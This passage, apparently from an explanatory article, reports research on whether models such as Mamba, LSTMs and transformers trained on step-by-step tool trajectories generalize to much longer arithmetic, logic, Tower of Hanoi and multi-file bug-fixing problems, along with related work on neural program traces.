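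Every column requires the same small decision. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, plus 40 for columns where one number has run out. Training took 2,000 steps with at least 128 sums in each, so it included at least 256,000 sums, enough to cover every combination many times. A 1,000-digit sum requires more of these decisions but no new kinds. The numbers in training also varied in length, which favours learning to look for the end of a number over learning to count columns.

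### From 10 digits to 1,000

The researchers trained several small models from scratch on trajectories like this one. In the arithmetic tests, a run counted as correct only if the whole trajectory was right. After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba and the LSTM made no mistakes at 1,000 digits, the longest sums in the test. The transformers failed on sums longer than those in training.

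For three other kinds of task, the table gives the largest problem on which each model scored above 5%, and the model's score on it. In the logic task, the model had to evaluate a network of AND and OR operations, written as Python code, by searching the code for one variable after another.

| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | LSTM | Transformer (Pythia) | Transformer with a 512-token sliding window |
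|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by one digit | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) | 13 (25%) |
| Multiplying by two digits | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) | 20 (33%) |
| Logic network | 10 nodes | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) | 500 (9%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

When multiplying by one digit, the LSTM was perfect at 500 digits but seems to have failed almost completely at 1,000, so even a perfect score on a long test can be misleading. These are the best results from several training runs.

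Mamba's 49% success rate on the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi is stronger than it looks, because one wrong token makes a run fail and the full trajectory is more than 385,000 tokens long. Solving 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, 16 times as many as the 255 for 8 disks. A model that gets 99.75% of the tokens right would make about 960 mistakes in a run. To succeed 49% of the time, it can make only about one mistake in 540,000 tokens. The 49% comes from the best of ten training runs, which started from different random weights and gave very different results.

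The researchers also varied how Mamba learned addition. When it had to predict the tool's replies, it did poorly even on five-digit sums. When it answered directly, or made one call to a calculator, it was perfect on five-digit sums but generalized little or not at all to longer ones. These failures probably occurred because training on short sums didn't teach Mamba to copy or calculate long ones in one go. The theorem about single calls doesn't explain them, because a 1,000-digit answer takes about 3,300 bits and Mamba's internal state, which contains at least 36,864 numbers, had plenty of room for it.

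### Fixing a bug in many files

One experiment in *To Infinity and Beyond* comes closer to what agents do. The researchers generated programs made up of many Python functions, each in its own file. One function needed a variable that the main program never passed on, so the fix was to pass it through every function in between. They collected about 100,000 trajectories from each of three agents:

- a scripted agent that printed all the files and then wrote out all the changes at once;
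- a scripted agent that ran the program, fixed up to three files, ran it again, and continued until it worked;
- a language model with 32 billion weights, working through ordinary shell commands.

They then trained two models with 1.4 billion weights each, a Mamba and a Pythia transformer, both already pretrained on the same general text collection. The programs in the training data had up to 16 functions, and training used at most 8,192 tokens of each trajectory.

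Both models did well on small programs, where the transformer was better at imitating the language model, with a success rate above 90%. On programs larger than those in training, Mamba kept much more of its accuracy than the transformer, but only when trained on one of the two agents that worked in rounds. When trained on the agent that changed everything at once, it failed on large programs. This fits the arithmetic results, since each round is a small task of about the same size however many files there are.

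### Earlier networks that learned from program traces

Researchers had trained networks on records of correct steps long before language models used tools. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, gave an LSTM a scratch pad with movable pointers and a set of small procedures that could call each other. They trained it on traces of these calls for sums of up to 20 digits, with 32 examples of each length, and it then added 3,000-digit numbers without a mistake. Apple's 1,000-digit sums are shorter, but they show that standard language-model designs can learn such a method from tool commands written as tokens.

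Reed and de Freitas also trained their network to sort lists of up to 20 numbers. It could sort longer lists, but with about 60 numbers or more, its pointers swept along the list for the wrong number of steps. The network's internal state carried over from one sweep to the next, so its behaviour could depend on how long it had been running.

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) fixed this by changing only the traces. In the new traces, a procedure does one piece of work and then calls itself to handle the rest, instead of looping. The software clears the network's internal state at every call. The table shows how many lists the network sorted correctly with bubble sort and quicksort.

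| Method and training | List length in the test | Looping traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of up to 2 numbers | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of 5 numbers | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |

Because each call now has a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many cases to check. Cai and colleagues checked them all, which proved that their trained networks are correct on inputs of every length. Schuurmans proved universality in much the same way, with 29 checks. The method only works when each call has a short list of possible inputs, so it doesn't extend to steps such as reading an email or a photograph.

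### Transformers that write out the tape

Other researchers have tried to get the same benefit without a tool by having a transformer write out the steps of a Turing machine. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained transformers to copy the whole tape at every step with a small change. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the models added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by one- or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. They used a position scheme that limits some attention heads to the nearest few tokens. The researchers also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, and these models predicted a single step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as in training. The researchers didn't test whole runs, where mistakes could accumulate.

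The copying can fail when a sequence occurs twice on the tape, because the model finds its place by matching the last few tokens and can continue from the wrong place. The proof by Hou and colleagues that transformers can run such programs therefore excludes repeated sequences.

In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They generated training text by running Python programs that recorded each step. At every step, the model first copies the values it needs from earlier in the text and then calculates, so copying serves the same purpose as a `read` command. On addition, the trained model scored 97.0% at the lengths used in training, 92.5% on longer problems and 86.5% on the longest. An older method, which labels each digit with its position, scored 57.0%, 34.5% and 24.0%.

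*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, April 2026) explains why written-out steps so often fail on longer problems. The paper studies an idealised learner with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings. This learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer problems only within TC⁰, a class that already contains everything a transformer can compute without writing steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that written steps can let a transformer compute more still holds, but it concerns expressivity, meaning what a transformer can compute with suitable weights.

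Kraus and colleagues identify two obstacles, copying text that contains repeats and finding the latest of several entries about the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has to do the second at every step. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by giving each cell its own marker and recording only changes, with the old value and the new one. If a cell started at 0 and its log contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without knowing which entry came last.

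With an unlimited supply of markers, the idealised learner can provably learn any Turing machine's method and apply it at lengths greater than those in training. In experiments with small transformers, the gains were limited. On a task that tracks the order of five objects, markers alone let the model generalise to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved this further.

An external store removes both obstacles more simply, because `read` returns a cell's latest value and the model never has to copy the rest of the tape.

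### What the transformers' failure says about larger models

The transformers in Apple's experiments had external memory but still failed on long problems. They had trained on short runs, and in longer runs the accumulated commands and replies made the text in their context window longer than any in their training. Mamba's internal state, by contrast, stays the same size throughout a run. The transformers may therefore have failed more because of the unfamiliar text length than because they hadn't learned the steps.

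*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* provides the best evidence for this. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to run programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. Whenever the model finishes part of a calculation, the software erases the working and keeps only the result, much as in the `call` and `return` system described earlier. After training on random programs with traces of up to 128 lines, the model ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication, with traces of up to 7,552 lines, and got every token right.

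Like the adding machine, this model learned a small, fixed set of moves. Xu and colleagues generated examples of rare situations so that training covered every move. They also used a lot of data, about 490 billion tokens based on their batch size and number of steps. The program and its data must still fit in a window of 4,096 tokens, so the model is universal only up to that limit.

Meyerson and colleagues' million-move Tower of Hanoi run, which used a fresh, short prompt for every move, supports the same conclusion. Today's agents fall somewhere in between. They have trained on much longer texts than Apple's transformers, and their software often clears old tool results, but some of the history stays in the context window.

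But limiting how far back attention reaches is not enough by itself. The transformer with a 512-token sliding window did no better overall than the one without. Its window held the most recent text, whereas Xu and colleagues' software keeps exactly what the next step needs.

The failure is weak evidence about whether large pretrained models can learn to use a store. Even the largest transformer in the Apple experiments had less than a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hua and colleagues report that some commercial models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, solved their tasks well without the special training. Still, the results give developers a reason to keep each step's text short and similar to the training text, whatever the model's size.

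### Where the trajectories come from

Someone has to know a method before anyone can write out its steps. For addition, the researchers wrote a program that generated correct trajectories, and a similar program could have done the sums much faster. The experiments provide evidence about learning, but they don't show a model discovering an algorithm.

Models trained this way can also learn narrow skills. Hua and colleagues found that training on one task did little to improve performance on others, even when they relied on the same kind of algorithm. Xu and colleagues' model is much more general because its input includes the method, written as a MicroPy program, and the model only has to carry it out. A person still has to write that program.

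Another model can supply the trajectories, as in the bug-fixing experiment. That teacher had a lot of help from its instructions, which described the bug, explained how to fix it and told it to work on no more than three files at a time. It also succeeded less often on larger programs, so the researchers kept only its shorter successful runs.

Keeping only successful runs doesn't ensure that they show a general method. The scripted agent that changed every file at once produced correct fixes, but Mamba failed on large programs after learning from it. A developer who collects successful runs on small programs could easily include some that show a general method and some that don't. Checking that the bug is gone won't distinguish them, but trying each method on a much larger program might.
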